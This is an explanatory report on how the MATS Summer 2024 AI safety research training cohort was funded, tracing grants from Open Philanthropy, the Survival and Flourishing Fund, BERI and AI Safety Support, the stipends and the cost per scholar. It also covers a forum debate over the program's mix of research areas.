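# How the MATS Summer 2024 cohort (MATS 6.0) was funded

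## What MATS is and how it was paid for before 2024

MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, is a research training program in Berkeley, California, for people entering AI safety, the field that works on preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. ("ML" stands for machine learning, and "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) The program ran twice in 2024. Established researchers, called mentors, each supervise a small group of early-career participants, called scholars, for ten weeks, and MATS handles nearly everything else. Grants and donations fund the program. The sixth cohort, MATS 6.0, ran from 17 June to 23 August 2024 and was the largest to date, with about 90 scholars and 40 mentors.

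### What the program does

A mentor brings a research agenda and often has only an hour or two a week to discuss it. The program supplies housing, an office, computing, travel and seminars with outside researchers, and it arranges a stipend. It also employs research coaches, who help scholars scope a project, plan their time and communicate with their mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) explains that scholars can also tell coaches about difficulties they have a motive to hide from their mentors, who judge which scholars go further. The coaches therefore don't share what they hear with the people doing the judging.

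In Summer 2023, each scholar wrote a research plan halfway through, describing a specific way AI could cause harm and a project meant to address it, and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. Some scholars then stay for a funded research extension, which lasted four months in 2024. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 scholars who applied for the extension after Summer 2023. It gave weight to whether applicants had already won outside funding, typically from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the program's largest funder, or from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers.

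MATS chooses mentors first and lets them choose their scholars. The number of places depends on how much money comes in. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, says this funding depends in part on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. When there isn't enough money for all the scholars the mentors want, MATS's executives allocate places according to how much they think each additional scholar would add. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a new mentor gets one, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS is also unlikely to hold back significant money for a later program if it could pay for one more scholar now, so each cohort needed new grants.

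### The claimed shortage of researchers

MATS exists because its founders think AI safety has too few capable people. In spring 2024, MATS called reducing the risks of unaligned AI the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problem". Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so a single cohort of 60 would equal about an eighth of that number.

MATS had plenty of applicants. For Winter 2023-24, 429 people applied and MATS accepted 15% of them. The program was limited by money and mentors' time. Of the mentors it surveyed, 95% said that time spent on another scholar would have come out of their own projects. Some of the scholars were also already on their way into the field. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with another mentor. For these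 scholars, MATS provided supervision, company and perhaps faster progress, more than it brought new people into the field.

Rocket and colleagues found that scholars saw funding as a bigger obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter program than at the start. In *MATS funding*, its page on the charitable crowdfunding site Manifund, MATS lists the risk that there might not be enough jobs or funding for all its alumni. It answers that some alumni start organizations that hire others, such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and it predicts that the field will gain more employers and funders. It also counts alumni who return to universities or industry as successes if they do more relevant work there. The claimed shortage of researchers is most plausible as a shortage of people who can already do this research well or supervise others doing it.

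### Growth from 2021 to early 2024

The program began in late 2021 as a joint project with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and was called SERI MATS for its first years. According to Manifund, it had 30 scholars and 5 mentors early on. The fourth cohort, in Summer 2023, had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. That summer, MATS admitted 69 of 461 applicants to a preliminary training phase, and one mentor found nobody good enough to take.

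The following winter's cohort had 63 scholars, barely more than the previous one, but noticeably more mentors. The winter retrospective lists 20 mentors in its introduction but names 23 later, so the exact increase is uncertain. MATS described itself as funding-constrained in both cohorts. It estimated that cutting the stipend made room for about 18 of the winter scholars and that small donors on Manifund paid for 8.5 places. By May 2024, MATS had supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors in all. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the organization, now puts the number of researchers at 446.

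### BERI, AI Safety Support and MATS Research

For most of this time MATS was not a legal entity, so it could not receive grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) received the money as its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages funds for a project that is not yet a charity itself. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI mainly helps university research groups do things that are, in the words of BERI (2024), "difficult or impossible" through a university's own administration. MATS roughly fitted that description because it had started at Stanford. BERI was small for the sums involved, with a full-time core staff that grew from one person to two during 2023.

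Some of the money went through AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that dates from 2020 and, according to CivicGraph's *AI SAFETY SUPPORT LTD*, also offers fiscal sponsorship. From late 2022 it received its own grants for MATS. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter program MATS covered office, housing, travel and computing costs but paid scholars nothing directly, and AI Safety Support offered the stipends. Its grants were therefore probably mostly stipend money, while BERI's mostly paid for running the program, although Open Philanthropy's notices give no such breakdown.

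The third body is MATS Research Inc., the independent charity that now runs the program. Accounts of its origin differ in wording. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists BERI as the fiscal sponsor of "MATS Research Inc." before 2024, and lists the charity's donations starting with "our independent incorporation". The first donation listed is from January 2024, so a reader could easily conclude that the company dates from that month.

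MATS Research's federal tax return for 2024, which Siviq republishes, gives 2023 as the charity's year of formation and shows no revenue for 2023 and no assets at the start of 2024. MATS also lists a Form 990-N for 2023, the short notice that very small charities file instead of a full return. So the charity existed only on paper in 2023, and BERI had in practice been sponsoring the MATS program.

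MATS Research, founded in 2023, took over from BERI in steps during the first half of 2024, while MATS was raising money for its sixth cohort. BERI sent MATS Research a first $1,000 on 29 January 2024 and made much larger transfers later. That spring, MATS still described the program on its website as an initiative supported by BERI, and a donor on Manifund's page reported giving through BERI with a mention of MATS. By June, Open Philanthropy was awarding money directly to the new charity, as its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* confirms.

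### How the two main funders decide

At Open Philanthropy, an employee called the "grant investigator" looks into a proposal, and the organization then recommends a grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of these grants. Open Philanthropy publishes a notice of a few lines for the public. A typical one from 2021, for $210,000 in stipends on a SERI summer fellowship, lists the investigator (Claire Zabel), the recipient, the purpose and the earlier grants it follows. It also includes a note that the investigator reviewed the page but did not write it. The notices for MATS follow the same pattern, with no justification for the amount and no account of what Open Philanthropy expected in return.

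The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants chiefly for the donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It publishes its method, which it calls the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process". Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the round for the second half of 2023, in which six recommenders assessed the applications. Each recommender specified a marginal value function for every applicant, which gives the value of each additional dollar based on how much the applicant already has. An algorithm then gave the recommenders turns, and on each turn it allocated money to the applicant for whom that recommender's function was highest.

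This invented example is simplified to two recommenders (A and B), two applicants (X and Y) and $30,000 in steps of $10,000. Each number is the value a recommender puts on an applicant's next $10,000.

| Turn | Recommender | Next $10,000 to X | Next $10,000 to Y | Money goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | X |
| 2 | B | 2 | 9 | Y |
| 3 | A | 6 | 3 | X |

X ends up with $20,000 and Y with $10,000. A's value for X falls from 10 to 6 because X already has its first $10,000, and A's value for Y falls from 7 to 3 because B has just given Y money. X gets a second payment because A wants it to, even though B sees almost no point in it. As SFF intends, the system generally favors applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everybody finds acceptable.

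The process depends on human judgment as well as the algorithm. The recommenders see a first table of results, discuss it, and revise their numbers until the last meeting. The funders (Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute in this round) decide how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the amounts at the end.

For MATS in 2023, though, the S-Process did not determine the sum. SFF can also make a Speculation Grant, which it releases before the main round is over, and it had awarded MATS $885,000 in this way. The round itself then produced a recommendation of $48,000. Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program with Tallinn as its largest funder, had recommended another $297,818. Under the rules, a Speculation Grant larger than the later recommendations replaced them, so MATS was due $885,000, paid through BERI as general support. The two slower assessments add up to $345,818, or about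 39% of that. MATS did much better from the fast route than it would have from the careful one. (Lightspeed recommended a separate $282,300 for MATS London Ltd, also through BERI.)

### Open Philanthropy's grants for the first five cohorts

Open Philanthropy supported MATS from the start. Its first grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for what it described as a two-month program for students, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* dates them to November 2021. A year later it also began funding MATS through AI Safety Support, with the grants listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy classified the two recipients' grants differently. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* puts BERI's share under risks from advanced AI, while AI Safety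 Support's share came under building the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists the award for the fifth cohort, which ran in winter. The totals below are simple sums.

| Cohort | Awarded | To BERI | To AI Safety Support | Total | Notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | November 2021 | $195,000 | none found | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
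| Second | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | none found | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | $3,585,268 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| Fourth (Summer 2023) | June 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | $1,669,782 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
| Fifth (Winter 2023-24) | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | $3,373,999 | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |

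Open Philanthropy gave a further $245,000 to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for its own collaboration on MATS (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*). That brings Open Philanthropy's total before 2024 to just over $10 million.

The fourth cohort got less than half as much grant money as the third, even though MATS was turning down scholars that summer whom its mentors would have taken. Money left over from the third cohort's grants might explain some of the drop, but nothing in the notices confirms this.

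The November 2023 awards, which total $3,373,999, are the baseline for judging what donors gave MATS 6.0, but some of that money may not have been for the winter program. The smaller award, to AI Safety Support, was explicitly for the Winter 2023-24 program. The larger one consisted of two grants to BERI, which Open Philanthropy described only as support for MATS, without naming a cohort. On Manifund, MATS also mentions a recent Open Philanthropy grant, without giving a date. That grant covered twelve months of "runway", the cost of keeping the organization going between programs, but not the cost of running another cohort. One of the two BERI grants may well be this one. If so, part of the $3,373,999 paid staff while they prepared the summer program, and the full amount overstates what Open Philanthropy spent on the 63 winter scholars.

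## Raising the money and choosing the cohort, January to June 2024

MATS opened its summer program on 17 June 2024, six days after receiving its largest payment of the year. The payment came from Open Philanthropy, again the main funder. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* lists two grants from May, worth $2,381,609 together, to the charity that offered scholars their stipends. Its *MATS Research* lists two more from June, worth $3,382,029 together, to the new charity taking over the program. The four grants total $5,763,638.

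Both notices have "MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0" in their titles, so the money was for the summer cohort and the winter cohort after it. Open Philanthropy does not say how much was for each. An even split would be about $2.9 million each, less than the $3,373,999 it awarded in November 2023, when MATS had only 63 scholars to support. The comparison is rough because some of the November money may have paid staff between programs, but it suggests that MATS either spent more than half of the joint award on the summer cohort or had other funding.

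The stipend money is a little easier to divide between the cohorts. *Apply to MATS 7.0*, the call for applications to the winter cohort, offers each scholar $12,000 from AI Safety Support. If summer scholars got the same amount and each cohort had about 90 people, stipends would total $2.16 million, which is most of AI Safety Support's award. About half would go to each cohort.

### Payments by date

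MATS publishes the date and amount of each cash donation to MATS Research. The table lists the 2024 donations in order, with a running total. It leaves out the money that went to AI Safety Support, for which only the month of the award is known.

| Date (2024) | Paid by | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January | BERI | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 February | BERI | $499,000 | $500,000 |
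| 10 May | BERI | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 June | BERI | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 4 June | Foresight Institute | $70,000 | $1,570,000 |
| 11 June | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | $4,570,000 |
| 16 October | Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | $4,614,000 |
| 15 November | Open Philanthropy | $382,029 | $4,996,029 |
| 29 November | Manifund | $8,365 | $5,004,394 |
| 27 December | Founders Pledge | $584,000 | $5,588,394 |
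| 30 December | Open Philanthropy | $660,000 | $6,248,394 |

Open Philanthropy's money came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that handles giving for many donors. The payments of 11 June and 15 November add up to the $3,382,029 in the June notice. That notice covers two grants, so each payment could be one of them. The smaller might have been for the winter cohort, but MATS doesn't say what either payment was for.

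MATS Research therefore had $4.57 million by opening day, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy and BERI. This was more than it needed for the rest of the year, so it could cover its summer bills without waiting for the autumn and winter payments. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the charity for people seeking or making grants, puts the charity's 2024 spending at $2.9 million and its year-end net assets at $3.4 million. These figures would miss any program costs that BERI or AI Safety Support paid directly.

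The $1.5 million from BERI was probably left over from earlier donations for MATS, which BERI had to hand over as the outgoing fiscal sponsor. The most likely source is the $2,641,368 from Open Philanthropy that Good Ventures lists for November 2023. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for more of the summer program than its 2024 grants alone would suggest. Adding BERI's transfers to those grants would measure the cash available, but it would overstate what donors gave in 2024.

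### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

On Manifund, MATS names Open Philanthropy and SFF as funders it generally applies to. SFF recommended a large grant to MATS in 2024, but most of the money seems to have come too late for SFF to have been the other main funder of MATS 6.0.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) covers a round held in the second half of the year. It lists $639,000 for MATS Research for general support, the fourth largest recommendation. Of this, $55,000 was a Speculation Grant. That left $584,000, the same amount Founders Pledge paid MATS on 27 December, four months after the program ended.

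The inference that these are the same $584,000 is well supported. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, a list of that charity's grants, includes $1,096,000 to the Center for AI Safety and $540,000 to the Safe AI Forum. Both sums also exactly match the balances of SFF's 2024 recommendations for those groups after subtracting their Speculation Grants. Kindora dates these grants and the MATS grant to 2025, though MATS received its grant in December 2024. Kindora's figures for Palisade Research and Longview Philanthropy are higher than the SFF balances, perhaps because those groups had other donors.

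Founders Pledge runs a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors can direct gifts to other charities, according to ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc*. It thanks Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind SFF's 2024 round, as one of its supporters. The simplest explanation is that Tallinn paid the SFF balances through Founders Pledge.

The $55,000 could have come earlier, since SFF releases Speculation Grants ahead of the main round. But MATS lists no payment of that size in 2024, so when and how the money arrived is unknown. Even if it arrived in time, it would have paid for only about two extra scholars.

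The better evidence that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helped pay for the summer program is the $885,000 Speculation Grant from its 2023 round, which went through BERI. SFF describes the grant as general support, so MATS could spend it on either the winter or the summer program. In their acknowledgments for the winter program, Rocket and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and donors on Manifund, and say it could not have run without them, but they do not mention SFF. This is weak evidence that the $885,000 was still unspent in the spring, though they may simply have left SFF out.

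BERI's accounts do not settle the matter. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists an $881,000 grant from Founders Pledge to BERI in 2023. The amount is close to $885,000, but the grant's stated purpose is two university collaborations and MATS London, a separate grantee. BERI also received $4,807,310 that year from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for a purpose given only as "Public Safety". That foundation handled Open Philanthropy's payments to MATS in 2024 and an SFF payment to MATS in 2025, so its name on a grant doesn't identify the donor.

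Only one entry for 2024 mentions MATS. It lists $237,000 from Good Ventures and doesn't name a cohort. This might be one of the two grants from November 2023, paid a few weeks later. BERI had the means to support a summer program, with total assets of almost $7.0 million at the end of 2023 according to Cause IQ, but Cause IQ's profile doesn't show how much of that belonged to MATS.

If MATS spent all of the $885,000 and the $55,000 on the summer cohort, SFF would have contributed $940,000. That is about a third of Open Philanthropy's share, assuming its 2024 grants were split evenly, and would make SFF an important second funder. However, the dates alone confirm only Open Philanthropy as a main funder, and the $584,000 helped MATS in later periods.

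### The appeal to small donors

In spring 2024, MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd wrote on Manifund that MATS again expected less funding for the summer than its ideal program would need. He asked for $24,400 for each scholar added to a program that was already running. He had announced some mentors and hoped to add others once more money was confirmed.

The company AE Studio surveyed people interested in effective altruism and AI alignment, and 26 respondents chose to give $40 to MATS. Soon afterwards, Kidd announced that the summer program needed no more money and that further donations would go towards the winter of 2024-25. In May he also wrote elsewhere that funding was not limiting MATS's current summer plans. The $3 million from Open Philanthropy had not yet arrived, so MATS was probably relying on a promise of it, or on the May award to AI Safety Support.

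Manifund's donors paid for few places in this cohort. Kidd later thanked them for supporting about 11 extra scholars in total, but 8.5 of those were in Winter 2023-24. The remaining 2.5 or so would have cost about $61,000 at the summer rate. Manifund's donors therefore added at most about 2.5 scholars to MATS 6.0, and possibly fewer, because Kidd had redirected donations to the following winter's cohort by the time he gave the total.

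MATS Research lists only one payment from Manifund for 2024, the $8,365 from November, which is about a third of the cost of one marginal place. Earlier donations could have gone through BERI. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who works at Google DeepMind, made a token gift on Manifund later in the year and explained that MATS was too large a funding opportunity to be a good fit for that community donation round.

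### How mentors chose scholars

In his appeal, Kidd reported 1,220 applicants for the summer, nearly three times the 429 who had applied for the winter. He expected to accept 3-5% of them, a rate he compared to MIT's. That would have meant 37 to 61 scholars. MATS took about 90, or 7.4% of applicants, and must have made more offers than that because some people declined.

The cohort was therefore nearly 50% larger than the top of Kidd's forecast. The most likely reason is that MATS received more money than he had counted on. He had made adding more mentors conditional on more funding, and his next report about the summer was that MATS had enough. He may instead have been guessing loosely, or allowing for more applications to come.

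The final number of applicants for the summer program alone is uncertain. In May, MATS reported the research interests of 1,331 people who had applied for either the summer or the winter program. MATS had closed general applications for the summer by then, but was taking winter applications until 1 August. If all 1,331 had wanted a summer place, 6.8% would have got one, so the uncertainty makes little difference to the estimate of how selective MATS was.

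One applicant described the application process in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. The process began with a short form asking for a résumé and some background. Weeks later, MATS sent a second form on which applicants chose mentors and answered those mentors' questions. The first part of this form listed 18 mentors, 10 of whom had set questions. Some wanted a few sentences and others several hundred words. A few mentors then asked for more writing, a timed coding exercise or a score from CodeSignal, a commercial programming test.

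In the winter, MATS could afford to offer CodeSignal tests to only 20-32% of each mentor's applicants. Rocket and colleagues report that for the summer it had secured enough money to test everyone who applied to a mentor needing engineering skills. MATS wanted to leave mentors more time for the candidates who passed.

Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. This applicant had twelve, nine of them in the week of 12 May, and received five offers. The mentors were more interested in machine learning research close to their own than in general software experience, and none quizzed the applicant on the details of past papers. The whole process took 31 hours, and the applicant eventually went elsewhere. Few people will have had so many interviews, so this account comes from one of the strongest applicants. Nanda held no interviews and relied mainly on a work task.

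After the interviews, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list of applicants. MATS made offers from the top of each list, up to the number of places it had budgeted for that mentor, and moved down the list when somebody declined. It had to set the number of places for each mentor in the second half of May or early June, when MATS Research had received only $1 million to $1.57 million of its eventual income for the year.

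### The dispute over the research mix

Mentors also determined what the cohort would study, and in May this led to an argument on LessWrong, an online forum where MATS had posted its winter retrospective. MATS had asked 23 winter scholars which employers they wanted to meet at a career fair, and their top three choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, doubted that most scholars could do the most good at these companies, and suggested the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, the model-testing group METR, or new organizations instead.

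Akash wanted MATS to take on many more mentors in governance, the study of how laws, institutions and agreements can keep AI safe. The ERA fellowship, a comparable program, planned to have two thirds of its fellows working on governance, including technical governance. Akash also argued that frontier AI companies can attract and pay for excellent staff far more easily than governments can. On this view, a charity that trains people for these companies gives the companies something they could buy themselves.

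Kidd replied that MATS lacked governance mentors, not money. It had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security for its next two programs, and seven more had expressed interest. Four governance mentors had confirmed for the summer, or six counting two who worked mainly on the values AI systems should have. For Summer 2023, MATS had approached seven people, and only one was interested. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already making good use of the available mentors, and that some researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's name or its social circle in Berkeley.

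Kidd's explanation answers the charge that MATS was neglecting governance to save money. It is less convincing about what was possible, because ERA was evidently able to find governance mentors. Part of the shortage was particular to MATS, as Kidd's explanation implies, and only four of the summer's 40 mentors worked on governance.

MATS planned to support less interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, and more work on oversight and control, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do even if they are untrustworthy. Evaluations, the third area, test models for dangerous abilities or behavior. The scholar numbers below are estimates, calculated by applying the percentages to cohorts of 63 and 90.

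| Research area | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2024 (planned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 44% (about 28 scholars) | 35% (about 32) |
| Oversight and control | 17% (about 11) | 27% (about 24) |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% (about 11) | 17% (about 15) |

Interpretability's share of the cohort would fall, but its number of scholars would not, because the cohort was growing. Oversight and control would more than double. Rocket and colleagues had also intended to raise the share of evaluations, but it would fall slightly under the plan. Kidd said the percentages reflected the mentors available as well as MATS's priorities.

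Nanda defended the scholars' interest in the companies, though he admitted an obvious bias because he worked at one. He thought it extremely important that whoever builds highly capable AI has a first-rate safety team. He also pointed out that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that early-career researchers can learn more engineering at the companies. Since 44% of the winter scholars had worked on interpretability, it made sense to him that they wanted to join Anthropic or DeepMind, which had strong teams in that area. He was skeptical of inexperienced people founding organizations. His defence covered only jobs on safety teams, and he agreed that it would be bad if scholars were joining teams that make AI more capable.

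Akash replied that MATS had partly shaped its scholars' interests, because it chose the mentors and had a say in which scholars got in. If it picks many interpretability mentors, it will get scholars who want interpretability jobs, most of which are at the companies. Another commenter objected to Kidd's use of mentors' ratings to show that scholars cared about reducing AI risk, since many of the mentors had chosen to work at or with the companies. Kidd answered that mentors from the companies had given 78% of their scholars at least 6 out of 10 for this motivation, compared with 90% for the other mentors. He suspected both that company mentors judged more strictly and that their scholars were less committed. The commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely.

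## What the money bought in summer 2024, and the cost per scholar

Applicants to MATS 6.0 could choose from 40 mentors, the most MATS had offered, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. The cohort had about 90 scholars, or about 2.25 per mentor. If the previous winter's program had 23 mentors, its ratio was about 2.7.

The standard commitment was 40 hours a week in person. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the summer allowed very promising applicants with other commitments to work 20 hours a week and exceptional applicants to take part online. Five of the 63 winter scholars had been fully remote. Any remote scholars in the summer would have needed no housing, so including them in an average over all 90 scholars would slightly understate the cost of a full place in Berkeley.

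### The research tracks

In May, MATS listed 24 of the mentors on its website, in six tracks. Seven were in interpretability, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research. Another seven were in oversight and control, including Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely. Five were in evaluations, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Owain Evans of Oxford. One mentor worked on value alignment and two on cooperative AI, which looks for ways to prevent conflict between AI systems that deal with each other and with people.

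The governance track was new. The website listed two of its four mentors, Nico Miailhe of PRISM Eval and Timothy Fist, who worked at two American think tanks. MATS had wanted governance research since the winter of 2022-23, when it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take scholars beyond the training phase. Rocket and colleagues treated the summer as a trial whose results would influence whether MATS continued with technical governance. At the cohort's average ratio of scholars to mentors, the four mentors would have had about nine scholars, a tenth of the total.

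### Stipends

Each scholar who completed the program was due $12,000. That equals $30 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks, so the hourly rate was unchanged from the winter. Stipends for 90 scholars would total $1.08 million.

The rate had been $40 an hour in Summer 2023. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS then asked alumni what they would have accepted, and the average answer was $13.50. About a third (35%) would have come without pay, and the others wanted $21.79 on average. A rate of $30 would have satisfied 85% of them. Some alumni attributed their low answers to savings, jobs they could return to, or the free housing and food.

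The survey could only reach people who had accepted the old stipend and already knew what the program was worth to them. Rocket and colleagues concede this, and they had heard of one person whom the lower rate discouraged from applying. Still, 1,220 people had applied for the summer by the time of Kidd's appeal, so $30 an hour evidently didn't leave MATS short of candidates.

The cut in the hourly rate also lowered a full-time scholar's total stipend by only $800, from $12,800 in Summer 2023 to $12,000 in Summer 2024, because the program grew from eight weeks to ten. At the old rate of $40 an hour, ten weeks would have come to $16,000. If the marginal cost of a summer place was $24,400 including the stipend, the lower rate made room for about 13 of the 90 scholars.

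The same method gives about 10 scholars for the winter, well below MATS's estimate of 18. MATS's figure makes more sense if the stipends had a separate budget. The $756,000 needed for 63 stipends of $12,000 would have paid for only 47 at $16,000, which is 16 fewer.

AI Safety Support offered the stipends separately, and MATS told scholars to regard the money as a private grant from that charity for independent research. Foreign scholars came on business-visitor visas or under the visa waiver program, and neither generally allows paid work for an American employer. This may be why MATS didn't pay the stipends itself, though MATS gives no reason.

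Scholars who also completed Nanda's four-week training program could expect another $4,800, and trainees he turned down afterwards got $4,800 too. In the winter, 24 trainees received this payment. If the number was the same for the summer, total stipends rise to $1,195,200. Half of the award in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* is $1,190,805. This is close enough to suggest that the award was for two cohorts' stipends and little else, although the number of summer trainees is a guess. The winter figures fit less well, because stipends for 63 scholars and 24 trainees would have cost $871,200 and Open Philanthropy had given AI Safety Support only $732,631. Some of the money must have come from elsewhere if everybody received the full amount.

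AI Safety Support's accounts are consistent with this role. According to CivicGraph (2026), which draws on the Australian charity register, it had the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff in 2023 and gave out $4.7 million, probably in Australian dollars, including $4.6 million abroad. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, JJ announced that the charity would pause its own services but continue to support several other projects. The accounts end in 2023, so they don't cover the summer 2024 payments. But MATS Research, the other obvious payer, listed no grants to individuals in its 2024 tax return, which rules it out, so the stipends almost certainly went through AI Safety Support.

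### Housing, food, travel and staff

On Manifund, MATS lists food, events, housing, office space and travel among the things donations pay for, but it gives no separate prices. Subtracting the stipend from the marginal cost leaves $12,400, or $1,240 a week, for everything else an additional scholar needed.

The 2024 tax return on Siviq gives some idea of the proportions, though it covers everything MATS Research spent that year, including parts of other cohorts.

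| Spending by MATS Research, 2024 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,284,514 |
| "Program specific expenses" | $1,001,411 |
| Accountants, lawyers and other outside services | $282,381 |
| Travel | $129,988 |
| Occupancy (rent and similar costs) | $116,474 |
| Everything else | $111,674 |

MATS Research assigned $28,576 of its occupancy costs to its programs, or $318 for each summer scholar, which is too little to house anyone in Berkeley for ten weeks. The housing costs must be recorded elsewhere, most likely in the $1 million of "program specific expenses", unless BERI paid for the housing directly. Those expenses plus program travel come to $1,107,501. At $12,400 each, 90 scholars would have cost $1,116,000. The two sums differ by less than 1%, but the first covers a whole year and the second ten weeks, so the match may be partly luck.

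Staff were the largest item. MATS Research had 27 employees at some point in 2024, and it paid its two co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, $123,879 and $112,551. Rocket and colleagues had expected to hire three or four more research managers for the summer. Research managers had largely replaced the coaches of earlier cohorts. They met most scholars weekly, as the coaches might have done, but they also reported the scholars' progress to mentors. MATS prioritized research experience in hiring because 40% of the mentors who had a manager in the winter wanted theirs to have more of it.

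It is hard to say whether the managers were worth their wages. After the winter program, MATS asked scholars how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their meetings with a manager. The median answer was $1,000 and the sum was $95,810. Mentors' answers added another $88,000. The total of about $184,000 would not have covered the two directors' pay for 2024, let alone a team of managers. However, the survey measured only what the meetings were worth to scholars and mentors. If managers allow a mentor to take an additional scholar, as Rocket and colleagues expect in better-funded cohorts, the total does not include that benefit.

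### Computing

Scholars who train or test AI models need to rent processors or pay for access to companies' models. MATS reimbursed computing costs in the winter, and its managers asked scholars about their needs every week. MATS mentioned no fixed allowance in its answers to summer applicants. By 2026, it was advertising $8,000 a month for each participant's computing, more than the monthly stipend of $5,000, but that is weak evidence about 2024.

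At least one group of scholars needed money beyond what MATS spent on them. In August 2024, Nanda directed $16,047 through Manifund to pay for computing for four MATS scholars, who wanted to scale up a new method quickly before a conference deadline. That is about $4,000 each, or a third of a stipend. The recipients later told Manifund that the money had been critical for some of their paper's results.

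Anthropic also gave model usage credits, which MATS values at $35,000 and dates to "Late 2024", after the ten-week summer program in Berkeley had ended. The credits may have gone to scholars on the extension or to the winter cohort that started in January 2025.

### Three estimates of the cost per scholar

| Method | Per scholar | For 90 scholars | Staff included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal cost | $24,400 | $2,196,000 | Probably little |
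| MATS's general figure | $35,000 | $3,150,000 | No |
| Half of Open Philanthropy's 2024 joint awards | $32,020 | $2,881,819 | Yes, in part |

The marginal cost is what Kidd asked donors for in spring 2024. It leaves out most fixed costs, such as the directors' salaries. It was also a forecast, unlike the $22,400 for the winter, which MATS calculated afterwards. Multiplying the marginal cost by 90 gives the cost of adding 90 scholars to a program that somebody else has already paid to set up.

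The $35,000 is an average that excludes staff time. On Manifund it appears next to a description of a cohort with 60 scholars and 15 mentors, so it probably dates from Summer 2023. A larger cohort would lower the average by dividing the shared costs among more scholars. If $24,400 of the $35,000 was marginal cost, the other $10,600 was each scholar's portion of the shared costs, or $636,000 for 60 people. Divided among 90 scholars, the same $636,000 would be about $7,100 each, and the average would fall to about $31,500.

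Adding staff brings the full cost to roughly $38,600 per scholar, or about $3.5 million for the cohort. MATS Research spent $1,284,514 on staff in 2024, and half of that, for one of the year's two programs, is about $7,100 per scholar. This estimate could be too low, because BERI may still have been paying some staff early in the year, or too high, if the marginal cost already included some staff time.

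Open Philanthropy's awards are one funder's contribution and need not equal what the program cost. I also assume that its joint award was split equally between the two cohorts, and there is slight support for this in the tax return. At the end of 2024, MATS Research held $2,943,308 that donors had restricted to particular purposes or periods. Half of the joint award, plus the $660,000 and $584,000 that arrived in the last week of December, comes to nearly the same amount, $2,935,015. But the $584,000 was probably SFF money for general support, which a charity wouldn't normally count as restricted, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

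The estimate of $38,600 is compatible with the tax return. By that estimate, the cohort cost MATS about $2.4 million excluding stipends, and MATS Research spent $2,926,442 in the whole year. But the return isn't enough to confirm the estimate, because it leaves out anything BERI paid for directly and its categories of program spending are unclear. It lists $1,191,653 for the MATS program and $1,024,181 for "general programs and events held for alumni", which seems far too much for alumni events alone and may include research extensions.

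The return is more useful for checking income. It shows revenue of $6,308,393, which is $59,999 more than the donations MATS lists for 2024, and $60,000 still owed to MATS Research at the end of the year. The amount owed accounts for the difference to within a dollar, so MATS's list of cash donations is probably complete.

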